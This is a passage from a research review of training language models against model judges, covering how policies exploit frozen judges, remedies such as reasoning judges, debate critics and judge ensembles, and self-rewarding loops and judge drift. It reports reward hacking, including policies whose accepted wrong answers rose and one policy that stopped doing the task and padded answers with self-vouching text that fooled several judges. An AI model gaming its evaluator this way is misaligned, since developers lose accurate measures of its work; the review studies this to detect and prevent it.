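| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.85 |

Acceptance rose in every cell where Wang logged it, but accuracy never rose by more than 0.04, averaged over seeds. Under the 3B Qwen judge, the small policy's acceptance rose from 0.57 to 0.91 while its accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. The errors in the wrong solutions the judge accepted were fairly ordinary. Wang and an AI agent read 220 of these solutions and found that the most common first mistake was a wrong plan for solving the problem (127), followed by arithmetic errors (54). The accepted wrong solutions were fluent and confident, and in nearly every cell they were shorter than the wrong ones the judge rejected.

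Accuracy on the training samples would have misled a developer here, because it rose in 11 of the 12 cells. In the four rising cells that Wang checked, this was mostly because the policy's random samples became more like its single most likely answer. With the 1.5B policy and the 3B judge, sampled accuracy rose by 0.23 in 50 steps, while the accuracy of the most likely answer changed by 0.035, within the margin of error.

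To check whether the policies could learn from a perfect judge, Wang repeated the recipe with the correct answer as the reward. The 1.5B policy gained 0.054 in accuracy (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), so the judges caused its flat curves. The 0.5B policy gained 0.022, with an interval that includes zero, so its lack of improvement under the judges is weak evidence against them. Its large falls under the judges are stronger evidence, because its accuracy held at 0.32 under the correct-answer reward.

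### The judge's quality or its lead over the policy

Better judges tended to be exploited less deeply. Over the 12 cells, the rank correlation between a judge's AUC before training and the depth of exploitation was −0.69 (interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each of the three model families, the larger judge ended up accepting fewer errors. Size was a poor predictor across families, where judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85.

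Wang contrasts this with the view, which he attributes to Kenton and colleagues, that the capability gap between policy and judge is what matters. Kenton and colleagues write that the problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. When they weakened their judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, the policy exploited it sooner. But weakening the judge while keeping the same policy both lowers the judge's quality and widens the gap, so this experiment fits either view.

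The two views can be separated only in cells where their predictions differ. Wang defined the judge's lead as the log-odds of its AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. The 3B judge led the 0.5B policy by 2.40, and the 7B judge led the 1.5B policy by 1.49, so under the gap view the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long. But it reached the halfway mark in depth after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7B judge. Wang also picked another pair in advance, and again the judge with the larger lead reached the mark sooner, after 19 steps with a lead of 1.76 compared with 37 steps with a lead of 0.99.

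These pairs are fairly strong evidence against the gap as the only factor, but twelve cells are too few to show which factor matters more. With only two policies, the lead is the AUC's log-odds minus one of two constants, so the two measures are correlated. The gap's correlation with depth was −0.30, and the interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00. The cells also share judges and policies, which makes the intervals too narrow. Neither correlation with the speed of exploitation was distinguishable from zero.

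The more serious limit is that the experiment hardly tests the situation Kenton and colleagues had in mind. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it came from a different model family and solved the problems about as well (0.585 against 0.61). That cell showed no evidence of a gap effect, but depth in the comparison cell had already reached 0.965, which left little room for a worse result. A judge far less capable than its policy could still behave as the gap view predicts.

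Wang wrote the specification for each stage before running it and lists where he deviated from it. Claude Opus 5.5 did all the computation and drafted the paper under his direction, so an independent replication would be more useful than usual.

### Predicting which errors a policy will exploit

A judge usually has many weaknesses, and a policy finds only some of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) propose that a weakness matters only if the policy already produces the error occasionally, since training can't reward an answer that never appears. They define an error's exposure as the share of the policy's answers that contain it, multiplied by the share of those answers that the judge accepts. With 256 answers per step, an error that appears in 2% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. An error that appears in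 1% of answers and that the judge accepts 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times, so the policy should exploit the first error sooner even though the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

To test this, they planted 14 known kinds of answer that contain no real solution, at different rates, in the data for a short preliminary training stage. They then trained a 1.5B policy with GRPO against seven judges, which, unlike Wang's, compared each answer with a reference. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The error with the highest exposure was exploited first in all 12, while the error that the judge accepted most readily was first in only 6. In six further runs with two planted errors each, predictions recorded before training were always correct about which error would be exploited first and roughly when it would appear. The predictions were also correct in three of four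 runs where a rule blocked one error.

Exploitation happened only on hard problems, which the policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. This is because GRPO gives each accepted answer a larger advantage when the judge accepts fewer answers in the group. If the judge accepts a fraction $q$ of a group of eight, each accepted answer receives an advantage of $\sqrt{7(1-q)/(8q)}$. The vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of answers on hard problems, for an advantage of 1.8, and about 64% on easy ones, for an advantage of 0.7. A wrongly accepted answer is therefore reinforced more than twice as strongly on hard problems, which tend to be the ones a developer most wants the policy to learn.

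The evidence comes from planted errors in one small policy over 300 steps. Before planting, only 19 of 174,760 answers showed any of the 14 errors, and runs without planted errors had no exploitation. Exposure also predicts only what happens first, since in several runs the policy later replaced the original error with one that the judge accepted more often.

Policies constantly write ordinary wrong solutions, and Wang's judges accepted between 16% and 56% of wrong answers before training (at a threshold that passed 80% of correct ones), so exposure was large from the first step. This may be why his policies needed no planted errors to start exploiting the judges, and why they were 30% of the way to full exploitation within 13 to 50 steps on average in every experimental condition. A developer can estimate exposure with relatively few samples, but must know which kinds of error to count.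 Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 samples per starting policy and problem set, about 5% of what one training run generates.

### Larger judges and judges that reason

The obvious remedy is a better judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges on general instructions, which have no answer key. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, as a proxy for ground truth. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores, some to score directly and others to reason first, and then used it to grade the policies trained against those judges.

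With training judges that didn't reason, most policies reached the top score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from the large judge rose and then fell. Larger training judges, up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the fall and raised the peak, but every policy ended up severely exploiting its judge. Neither a KL penalty nor giving the training judge a rubric written by the large judge for each prompt prevented this.

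Policies trained against reasoning judges kept improving by the large judge's scores. An audit of how often each judge agreed with the large judge would not have predicted this. A 14B judge without reasoning scored 87.8 out of 100 for agreement and a 4B reasoning judge scored 85.9, yet the 4B judge produced a much better policy by the large judge's scores. The reasoning had to be long, with about 980 tokens per verdict working better than 200 or 43. The judges also had to learn from the large judge's written reasoning, since reasoning judges trained only on its scores led to the same rise and fall as before.

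In the more than 100 answers the researchers inspected from one such 8B policy, it had stopped attempting the task and was adding text that vouched for its own response. The large judge accepted these answers, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the pattern. GPT-4.1, which was not used in training, accepted them too. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, ahead of several far stronger models.

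So the reasoning judges were still exploited, but in a way the experiment's own evaluator couldn't detect. One possible reason is that a judge trained to imitate another judge's reasoning also picks up its weaknesses, so outputs that fool the first tend to fool the second. The result also weakens any claim of progress based only on a stronger judge's scores, including some of the comparisons that used a language model as the evaluator. Human raters or tasks with checkable answers would have exposed the problem.

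The compute required also limits this remedy. The reasoning judges needed as many GPUs as the policies did, and a run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours.

### Giving the judge a critic

Kenton and colleagues kept the judge frozen but gave it better information. In their debate training, the policy writes a solution and then a short critique arguing that the solution is wrong. The judge reads both, and the critic is rewarded with the share of votes the solution loses. The judge stayed accurate for much longer than it did without a critic, and the policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, about 45% of the way from the plain judge's 72.6% to the answer key's 77.3%. More usefully, the policy stayed near its peak, so a developer without an answer key wouldn't have to guess when to stop training.

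The critic has the same incentive as the solver to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it won almost every case by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words or fewer. They think debate without such restrictions leads to exploitation of the judge by default. With the weakened judge, the critic often invented errors, and giving the solver an extra turn to reply offset much of the damage. Showing the judge two solutions at once, a common format in preference training, led to faster exploitation than showing it one.

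### What several frozen judges can and cannot remove

A developer can also use several judges, in the hope that an answer that fools one won't fool the others. *Judging the Judges*, by Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), tests this on a 4B Qwen3 policy, with judges that score medical and scientific answers against a rubric. When only the judge changed, the policy's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, ranged from 0.296 to 0.339. Averaging two judges' ratings gave a score of 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 from using each judge alone.

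Dropping the answers on which the judges disagreed worked better. When the two ratings differ by more than a set fraction of the scale, the method replaces the answer's reward with its group's average, so under GRPO the answer has no effect on training. With a threshold of 30%, this removed about 5% of answers and raised the score from 0.307 to 0.347. With a different pair of judges, the score reached 0.364 when the method also gave more weight to whichever judge was more certain of its rating.

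The gain over the best single judge is therefore 0.025, and it may not be reliable. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench prompts used to choose the threshold, a setting of 30% scored 0.330, while 25% and 35% scored 0.301 and 0.273, both lower than dropping nothing (0.314). Such large differences between neighbouring settings suggest that chance plays a part, and the HealthBench intervals come from resampling prompts, so they don't capture variation between training runs. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, each method was trained five times, and the gain (0.412 against 0.406) was not statistically significant.

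Disagreement also can't reveal an error that every judge makes. If three judges each accept 30% of wrong answers independently, all three accept only 2.7%, but if their errors coincide, the figure stays at 30%. Real judges' errors do overlap. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a three-judge ensemble that served as the training reward went from accepting 41.2% of the policy's wrong answers to 73.3%. Wang found some evidence that better judges share more errors. Wrong answers that fooled a weak Qwen judge rarely fooled a Llama judge, but some of those that fooled the larger Qwen judges did.

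Judges can also reject correct answers, and Yue and Vance show that a policy can generalize from these errors. Their policies earned 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". A lenient judge accepts so many answers that the policy never learns to abstain, so they made the judges stricter. A strict 9B Qwen judge then rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, the Llama policy replied "I don't know" to unseen questions about 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, but still answered nearly all questions about present-day capitals. It still knew most of the capitals it refused to name, and gave the right answer for 94% of them when "I don't know" was blocked.

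Those twelve verdicts were the cause. When the grader was as lenient overall as the answer key, changing them by hand from acceptance to rejection raised the refusals from 5% to 90%. Overall accuracy and refusal rate barely reflected the loss, so a developer would have to count refusals by question type to see it.

A majority vote of five judges, set to the same strictness, didn't help. It rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two policies lost 85% and 95% of the category. The judges came from different developers but wrongly rejected many of the same answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. Dropping answers on which judges disagree would therefore leave most of these errors in place. Liu, Harrington and colleagues acknowledge that it could also make matters worse by discarding cases in which only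 one judge raises a valid objection.

Wrongly accepted answers spread much less in the same experiments. The policy memorised them for the questions where it had earned the reward, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. Wang's policies did carry their exploitation over to held-out problems, probably because they wrote worked solutions, which have a style that a policy can reuse on any problem, whereas Yue and Vance's answers were a few words long. Yue and Vance also saw style carry over when they rewarded long answers, as answers to new questions became longer in all eight runs.

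For this kind of task, they recommended using no outside judge. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the key, and otherwise only "I don't know" earned a reward. This vote is a frozen self-judge that uses no labels, and across six pairings of policy and dataset it came within 0.2 points of the real answer key on a 100-point scale. It also avoided most of the category loss, with 9% and 11% of known former-state capitals refused. In one pairing it fell 3.4 points short because the policy's samples often agreed on wrong answers, and finding a better cut-off there required a labelled sample.

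## Letting the policy judge itself and improve as a judge

In Yue and Vance's vote, the untrained policy determines every label before training starts. A co-evolving self-judge instead grades each new batch with the policy's current weights, so it can use what the policy has learned during training.

Yuan and colleagues built the best-known version on Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023. They argue that the quality of an ordinary reward model limits the policy because the reward model stays fixed during training. Grading an answer against written criteria is itself an instruction-following task, so they reason that a model that gets better at following instructions should also get better at grading. Better grades would then produce better training pairs and a better policy, which becomes the next grader. They call this "a kind of virtuous circle", though they expect the gains to level off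 in practice.

A frozen judge can't improve, but its ability may not limit the policy, since Kenton and colleagues' policy outperformed its judge. The rest of the argument for self-judging depends mostly on whether a model that gets better at answering also gets better at judging. If it doesn't, the judge changes every round without improving.

### From seed data to the third model

The loop needs a model that can already answer and judge to some degree, so Yuan and colleagues prepared two seed sets from Open Assistant, a public collection of prompts with answers that people ranked. The answering set has 3,200 prompts with their top-ranked answers. The collection has no written evaluations, so to make the judging set they trained Llama 2 on the answering set alone and had it grade the human answers, giving each a short justification and a score out of 5. They kept the grades only where the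 scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking. Too many of the remaining scores were 4, so they discarded some of those, which left 1,630 examples for training and 541 for testing.

Supervised training on both sets produced the first model, M1. One round of the loop, with M1 grading its own answers, produced M2, and a second round produced M3. Only the last two of the paper's three iterations therefore involve self-judging. The contrast between good and bad answers seems to matter, because adding 11,254 answers with a perfect score to the supervised data instead did not improve the model.

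The policy supplied every label after M1, but a separate model, Llama 2-Chat, wrote the prompts. Anthropic's Claude 2 compared checkpoints every 200 steps to decide when to stop each round. Claude 2 was a weak external check because it could end a round that had started to make the answers worse.

### Separate results for answering and judging

| | Answering data only | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
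| *Answering* | | | | |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval 2) | – | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 6.85 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Average answer length, characters | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| *Judging* | | | | |
| Answer pairs ranked as people ranked them | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Prompts with the whole ranking right | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Rank correlation with people | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |

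GPT-4 judged the answers clearly better with each iteration. On 256 prompts, M2 beat M1 55.5% of the time and lost 11.7%, and M3 beat M2 47.7% of the time and lost 12.5%. The researchers found the same pattern when they rated answers to 50 prompts blind. Answers also more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the gain. Maths and logical reasoning barely improved, which they take as a sign that the training mostly helps the model use knowledge it already has. Accuracy on the ARC-Challenge science questions fell from 57.5% for M1 to 53.1% for M3.

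The gains in judging are smaller, and most of them came before the loop started. The judging seed data raised pairwise accuracy by 13.6 points, and two rounds of self-judging added 3.0. The test set has 541 examples with an average of 2.85 answers per prompt, which implies about 190 prompts and 500 pairs. An accuracy of 80% on 500 pairs has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so chance could account for much of the 3.0. The wording of the rubric had a far larger effect. The answering-only model ranked 65.1% of pairs correctly with a rubric that awarded points, but only 26.6% with one that described five levels of quality.

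The test also measures how well a model grades answers written by people, whereas the loop relied on M2 to grade its own answers.

### Does judging improve when no round trains it?

The DPO pairs in both rounds contain answers but no judgments, so any gain in judging has to transfer from training on answers. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions better will also follow grading instructions better. The evidence from smaller models is mixed.

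*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan et al., 2024) reran the self-rewarding loop on Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a baseline, adding only a control on answer length. The model agreed with human rankings on 63.2% of pairs before the loop, 64.1% after two rounds and 61.5% after four. In a second test, closer to the loop's own task, the judge picked the best and worst of seven answers from the original Llama model, and GPT-4 compared the two. GPT-4 agreed with the judge's choice 61.7% of the time before the loop, 54.9% after two rounds and 64.4% after four. Neither measure rose steadily, and the later CREAM paper also had trouble reproducing the self-rewarding gains on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

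In *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured the transfer from answering to judging during supervised training on human preference data. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained only on judging picked the human-preferred answer 66.5% of the time. Adding the preferred answers to its training raised this to 68.3%. Also adding answers written by a model already trained on human preferences raised the win rate on the original AlpacaEval from 5.8% to 20.3% but did not improve judging accuracy, which slipped to 67.8%.

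Model size may explain part of the disagreement. In the same experiments, training on answers raised judging accuracy by less than two points at 7 billion parameters and by more than five at 13 billion. If this gain keeps growing with size, a 70-billion-parameter model could improve as a judge where an 8-billion one doesn't. But the models in those experiments trained on answers labeled as good in the dataset, while a policy in the loop trains on answers it has judged good itself.

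### Training the judge on its own judgments

Most self-rewarding methods train the model to give better answers and rely on that skill carrying over to its judging (see the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026). Wu and colleagues' method, Meta-Rewarding, trains the judge directly. The same model answers prompts as the *actor*, grades the answers as the *judge*, and, as the *meta-judge*, compares two of its own judgments of the same answer and decides which applies the rubric more accurately.

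Each round uses 5,000 prompts. The actor writes seven answers to each, and the judge grades every answer eleven times and averages the scores. The actor's training pairs are chosen from these averages, with a correction for length because judges tend to favour long answers. A parameter $\rho$ sets the fraction of the score range that the top and bottom bands each cover. The shortest answer in the top band becomes the preferred one, and the longest in the bottom band becomes the rejected one. If the scores run from 4 to 5 and $\rho$ is 0.4, the top band covers scores of 4.6 and above, and the bottom band covers scores of 4.4 and below.

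The judge's training pairs come from its disagreements with itself. For each prompt, the method takes the answer whose eleven scores varied most and has the meta-judge compare every pair of judgments in both orders, up to 110 comparisons. The meta-judge tends to favour one position, so each win counts in proportion to how rarely that position wins. If the judgment in first place wins 60% of the time, a win from first place counts 0.4 and a win from second place counts 0.6. With $B_{mn}$ as the weighted wins of judgment $m$ over judgment $n$, each judgment gets a rating $\varepsilon$ that solves

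$$\max_{\varepsilon}\;\sum_{m,n}B_{mn}\,\log\frac{e^{\varepsilon_m-\varepsilon_n}}{1+e^{\varepsilon_m-\varepsilon_n}}$$

This applies the Bradley–Terry model from the DPO derivation to judgments instead of answers. The highest-rated and lowest-rated judgments form a DPO pair unless the preferred one is too long, and the model trains on answer pairs and judgment pairs together.

The prompts are the only outside input to this loop, although the starting model was trained on Yuan and colleagues' judging seed data. The loop also takes a lot of compute, with up to 385,000 judgments and 550,000 comparisons of judgments per round. Silva and colleagues describe a related method, Self-Rationalization, that can pick the better judgment with less compute, for example by choosing one whose score is the most common or matches a known correct score, though only the known score would add outside information.

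### Meta-Rewarding by round

Wu and colleagues trained the judge in rounds 1 and 2 and only the actor in rounds 3 and 4. The win rates below are against GPT-4 Turbo and are corrected for length. Arena-Hard is a set of more complex requests that a GPT-4 model also grades.

| Round | AlpacaEval 2, self-rewarding | AlpacaEval 2, Meta-Rewarding | Arena-Hard, self-rewarding | Arena-Hard, Meta-Rewarding | Agreement with people, self-rewarding | Agreement with people, Meta-Rewarding |
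|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% | 24.2% | 24.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 23.2% | 25.1% | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 26.3% | 27.4% | 64.1% | 66.6% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 28.2% | 27.6% | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 27.3% | 29.1% | 61.5% | 63.0% |

Meta-Rewarding finished ahead on both benchmarks, but judge training may not account for the whole lead. The gap on AlpacaEval 2 shrank to 0.6 points in round 3 and then grew to 4.0 in round 4, although neither round trained the judge. The two methods also used different length settings from round 2 onward. On Arena-Hard, the final gap is 1.8 points, and each score has a margin of error of about 2 points.

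The judge's agreement with people peaked after round 2 and was back at its starting level by round 4. Wu and colleagues attribute the decline to a growing difference between the policy's answers and the human answers in the test. On the test with seven answers per prompt, Meta-Rewarding's judge improved sooner than the baseline's, reaching 61.6% agreement after two rounds, compared with 54.9%. After four rounds the two were nearly equal, at 64.5% and 64.4%. Judge training may therefore have sped up the improvement without raising the final agreement.

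The meta-judge had deteriorated by the second round. It preferred the judgment with the higher score 63% of the time in round 1 and 98% of the time in round 2. Training on those preferences made the judge more generous, and its average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which leaves little room to separate good answers from better ones. The meta-judge's bias toward one position also grew despite the weighting, and Wu and colleagues say this held back round 3.

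*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* tested replacing the self-judge with Starling-RM-34B, an external reward model more than four times the policy's size. After one round, the policy's win rate was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% for Meta-Rewarding. The paper suggests that the larger model may have favoured long answers.

### A frozen copy as the judge

SELF-JUDGE, the method of Lee, Kim and colleagues, uses outside supervision only before the loop begins. It first uses a set of preference pairs to train one model both to write the preferred answer and to compare the two answers, replying with a single token, A or B, to say which is better. One copy of this model then becomes the policy and trains on fresh answers in every batch. A second copy stays frozen and serves as both the DPO reference and the judge, reading every pair in both orders.

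With human preference data and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, SELF-JUDGE won 44.9% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model on the original AlpacaEval. Offline DPO won 35.1%, and RLHF with a separate reward model won 33.5%. Much of the gain came from sampling answers from the model as it trained, since SELF-JUDGE won only 32.0% when all its training answers came from the starting model.

Lee, Kim and colleagues then replaced the frozen copy with the current policy as judge, making it a co-evolving self-judge. The win rate fell to 42.4%, and the MT-Bench score fell from 4.80 to 4.67. The differences are small and the paper doesn't report the spread across runs, but they go against the idea that a judge improves by changing along with the policy. A developer can still update the judge between rounds by splitting the trained policy into two copies again. Over three such rounds, in a version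 of the method that also trained on written reasons, the model's answers improved by less each time, and it could still pick out its own best answers.

### A log-ratio in place of a grading prompt

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, use an intrinsic reward, so their method, DICE, needs no grading prompt and no judging data. It starts from a model that has already gone through DPO once, because the log-ratio is zero before that. In round $t$, the policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and each answer $y$ scores

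$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)}-\alpha\,|y|$$

where $\pi_{t-1}$ is the current policy, $\pi_{t-2}$ is the policy one round earlier and $|y|$ is the answer's length in characters. An answer scores well if the last round of training made it more likely.

The length term is needed because without it the preferred answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues searched for the $\alpha$ that brought this difference close to zero. They also mix the policy's own pairs with pairs from the original preference data, 50% for a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model and 10% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The loop therefore keeps some outside supervision, which also shapes the judge because the judge is computed from the policy. Chen and colleagues call the original data human preference data, but Lee, Kim and colleagues, who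 used the same collection, report that GPT-4 supplied its ratings.

The log-ratio matched GPT-4o's judgment on 69.8% of 500 pairs of the policy's own answers, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 pairs. In the main experiments, the Llama 3 policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 18.2% to 25.1% and then to 27.6%. When the model was instead prompted to grade its own answers, the win rate reached 20.3% and then 21.8%. Chen and colleagues tuned the settings on AlpacaEval 2, but DICE also led on Arena-Hard.

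Both methods got worse in round 3, when DICE fell to 20.6% and the prompted version to 16.9%, below the starting model. Chen and colleagues think reusing the same prompts in every round may be one cause. The outside pairs did little for Llama 3, which reached 26.9% without them.

### Training both skills together

*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses outside labels throughout training. A single GRPO run trains one model on three kinds of task. On maths and coding problems, the model gets a reward for a correct answer. On open-ended prompts, it writes eight answers and scores them together, and those scores become the rewards. The third kind trains the model as a judge by having it score a set of answers whose true ranking comes from preference data. Its reward is Kendall's $\tau$, the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number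 of pairs. With three answers and one pair in the wrong order, the reward is $(2-1)/3$, or about 0.33. The open-ended prompts join after 100 steps, so the model has some practice at judging before its own scores are used as rewards.

The table compares how the five methods use outside supervision.

| Method | Judge | Outside supervision during the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | Current policy, updated every round | None in the labels, though Claude 2 decides when each round stops |
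| Meta-Rewarding | Current policy, with its own training in rounds 1 and 2 | None |
| SELF-JUDGE | Frozen copy of the starting policy | None, since all preference data comes earlier |
| DICE | Log-ratio of the last two policies | Old preference pairs, 10% to 50% of the data |
| URPO | Current policy, updated at every step | Preference data and checkable answers throughout |

Starting from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, URPO scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval. The same policy trained with a frozen judge, which had learned from the same preference data, scored 42.2, barely above the untrained base model's 41.6. On AIME, a difficult maths competition, URPO scored 16.5 and the frozen-judge version 12.1. URPO's lead on AlpacaEval also held for Qwen3 and for a Llama 3.1 model with extra training on reasoning, but training collapsed on the ordinary Llama 3.1 base model.

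Lu and colleagues also report that URPO produces a better judge than the frozen one it replaces, scoring 85.15 against 83.55 on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge prefers the better of two answers. The 85.15 comes from a run on preference data and reasoning problems, without open-ended prompts, so the model never trained on its own verdicts. The same run scored only 31.4 on AlpacaEval. They give no judging score for the balanced run that reached 44.8 on AlpacaEval, so it isn't clear that one model was good at both judging and answering.

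Lu and colleagues' run without preference data comes closest to testing whether practice at answering is enough to make a good judge. The model trained on reasoning problems and on open-ended answers that it graded itself, and its RewardBench score rose from 57.2 to 62.4. With preference data included, scores were about 85. Lu and colleagues conclude that self-generated rewards aren't enough to build a reliable judge from a base model. Yuan and colleagues' loop didn't test this, because their model had learned to judge from human rankings before it started grading its own answers.

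## Why a self-judge can drift away from quality

When a training loop without outside labels fails, its scores usually rise while its answers stop improving. This pattern has at least three possible causes, which need different fixes.

A *shared blind spot* is an error that the policy makes and the judge fails to detect because both rely on the same knowledge. This can happen even if the judge never changes. *Judge drift* is a change in the judge that moves its verdicts on the same answers away from true quality over the rounds. *Self-confirmation* occurs when the reward rises with the policy's own confidence, so training makes likely answers more likely whether or not they are right.

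A developer can tell these failures apart by pairing judges with answers from different checkpoints and scoring the answers again. If the starting judge accepts a larger share of the policy's later mistakes than of its earlier ones, the policy has found a blind spot in the judge. If a later judge accepts more mistakes than an earlier judge in the same set of answers, the judge has drifted. Under self-confirmation, the judge gives its highest scores to the mistakes the policy makes most often. Each test requires knowing which answers are mistakes, so most of the evidence comes from maths.

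### A judge that accepts more mistakes without changing

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered school maths problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and trained with DPO on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer. The model answered with reasoning switched off, which kept its accuracy low. Training raised the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test problems from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. In an otherwise identical run with labels from the answer key, accuracy rose by 0.03 and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 0.01. The inflated pass rate therefore came from the judge's labels, not from DPO.

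One model served as both policy and judge, which suggests a co-evolving judge, but the paper doesn't specify whether the judge used the trained weights or the original ones. When the original judge was frozen, its acceptance of wrong answers on 128 test problems still rose from 0.65 to 0.89. The judge in the loop shows the same rise on the same problems, so either it kept its original weights or the new weights made no visible difference. Judges that had no part in the training also accepted more of the policy's mistakes afterwards, with Llama 8B going from 0.48 to 0.57 and Gemma 12B from 0.76 to 0.92. These results point to a blind spot in the original judge that other model families partly share.

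The effect also appears when no weights change. A 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, then acted as the judge to choose among them. The judge's pass rate exceeded the true rate by 0.20 when it had one program to choose from and by 0.59 when it had 16, although the chosen programs passed the hidden tests about as often (27% and 29%). Choosing the answer the judge scores highest is enough to favor incorrect answers that it accepts, and training does this more thoroughly.

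The headline gap was large largely because accuracy was low. A pass rate can't exceed 1, so its lead over accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, which was about 0.8 here. With reasoning enabled, the 4B policy got 84% of problems right on a related test, and the gap after training was only 0.09. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the gap was slightly negative. A policy working on problems at the edge of its ability would still be vulnerable to a large gap. Chance also matters, since a repeat with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model produced inflation in only three of five runs.

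When the judge was told to solve the problem itself and to reject when uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the policy's answer in both cases. A judge that reaches its own answer independently can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7%.

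That error rate was so low because the self-judge was in effect much stronger than its policy. The judge could solve 93% of the problems when it worked them out, while the policy solved 20% with reasoning switched off. On the coding problems, where the 1.7B judge mostly wrote wrong solutions, committing to an answer first made its inflation slightly worse (0.64, against 0.59 without). The same step reduced an 8B judge's inflation from 0.38 to 0.23. When the policy was trained on the verdicts of a judge that solved each problem blind, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy didn't rise.

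### Evidence that the judge's standard moves

Direct evidence of judge drift is thinner, partly because few experiments score a fixed set of answers in every round. *RecurSE* (2026) comes close. It trains a 9-billion-parameter Qwen judge and uses a copy, synchronised at every step, as a checker that gives its own score from 0 to 4. Correct scores are available, so the checker's accuracy can be measured throughout the run. The checker became less accurate after roughly step 130, but the judge's accuracy on validation data did not reveal the decline. A developer who relied on validation accuracy alone would have chosen a checkpoint from around step 200. The paper attributes the decline to the model learning stylistic quirks in its training data.

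This drift occurred in a model trained as a judge, so it doesn't show how often models that mainly write answers drift in the same way. The closest example of that is Meta-Rewarding, whose judge gave higher scores as its meta-judge came to favour them. Better answers could explain part of the rise in the average score, but not why the meta-judge nearly always picked the higher of two scores for the same answer.

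A judge does not necessarily drift when its weights change. Chu and colleagues retrained their external judge, and its score on RM-Bench, a test for reward models, rose from 92.6 to 94.0.

There is also no settled way to measure drift. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes one minus the correlation between a judge's current scores and its starting scores on the same criterion, and notes that empirical validation "remains open". If every score rose by half a point, the correlation would still be 1, so the measured drift would be zero. A judge that learned to correct its early mistakes, however, would register as drifting. Only labels from outside the judge can show whether a change in its scores made them worse.

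### Rewarding the policy for what it already prefers

Self-confirmation is easiest to see with an intrinsic reward. Let $s_t=\log(\pi_t/\pi_0)$, which measures how much likelier an answer has become since the start. Suppose that every round uses $s_t$ as its reward, takes the current policy as its reference and reaches its exact optimum. The next policy is then $\pi_t\exp(s_t/\beta)$, rescaled. Taking logarithms and subtracting $\log\pi_0$ gives

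$$s_{t+1}=\left(1+\frac{1}{\beta}\right)s_t-\log Z_t(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so each round of self-judging multiplies the gap between any two answers by $1+1/\beta$, whereas a frozen judge adds the same amount to the gap in every round.

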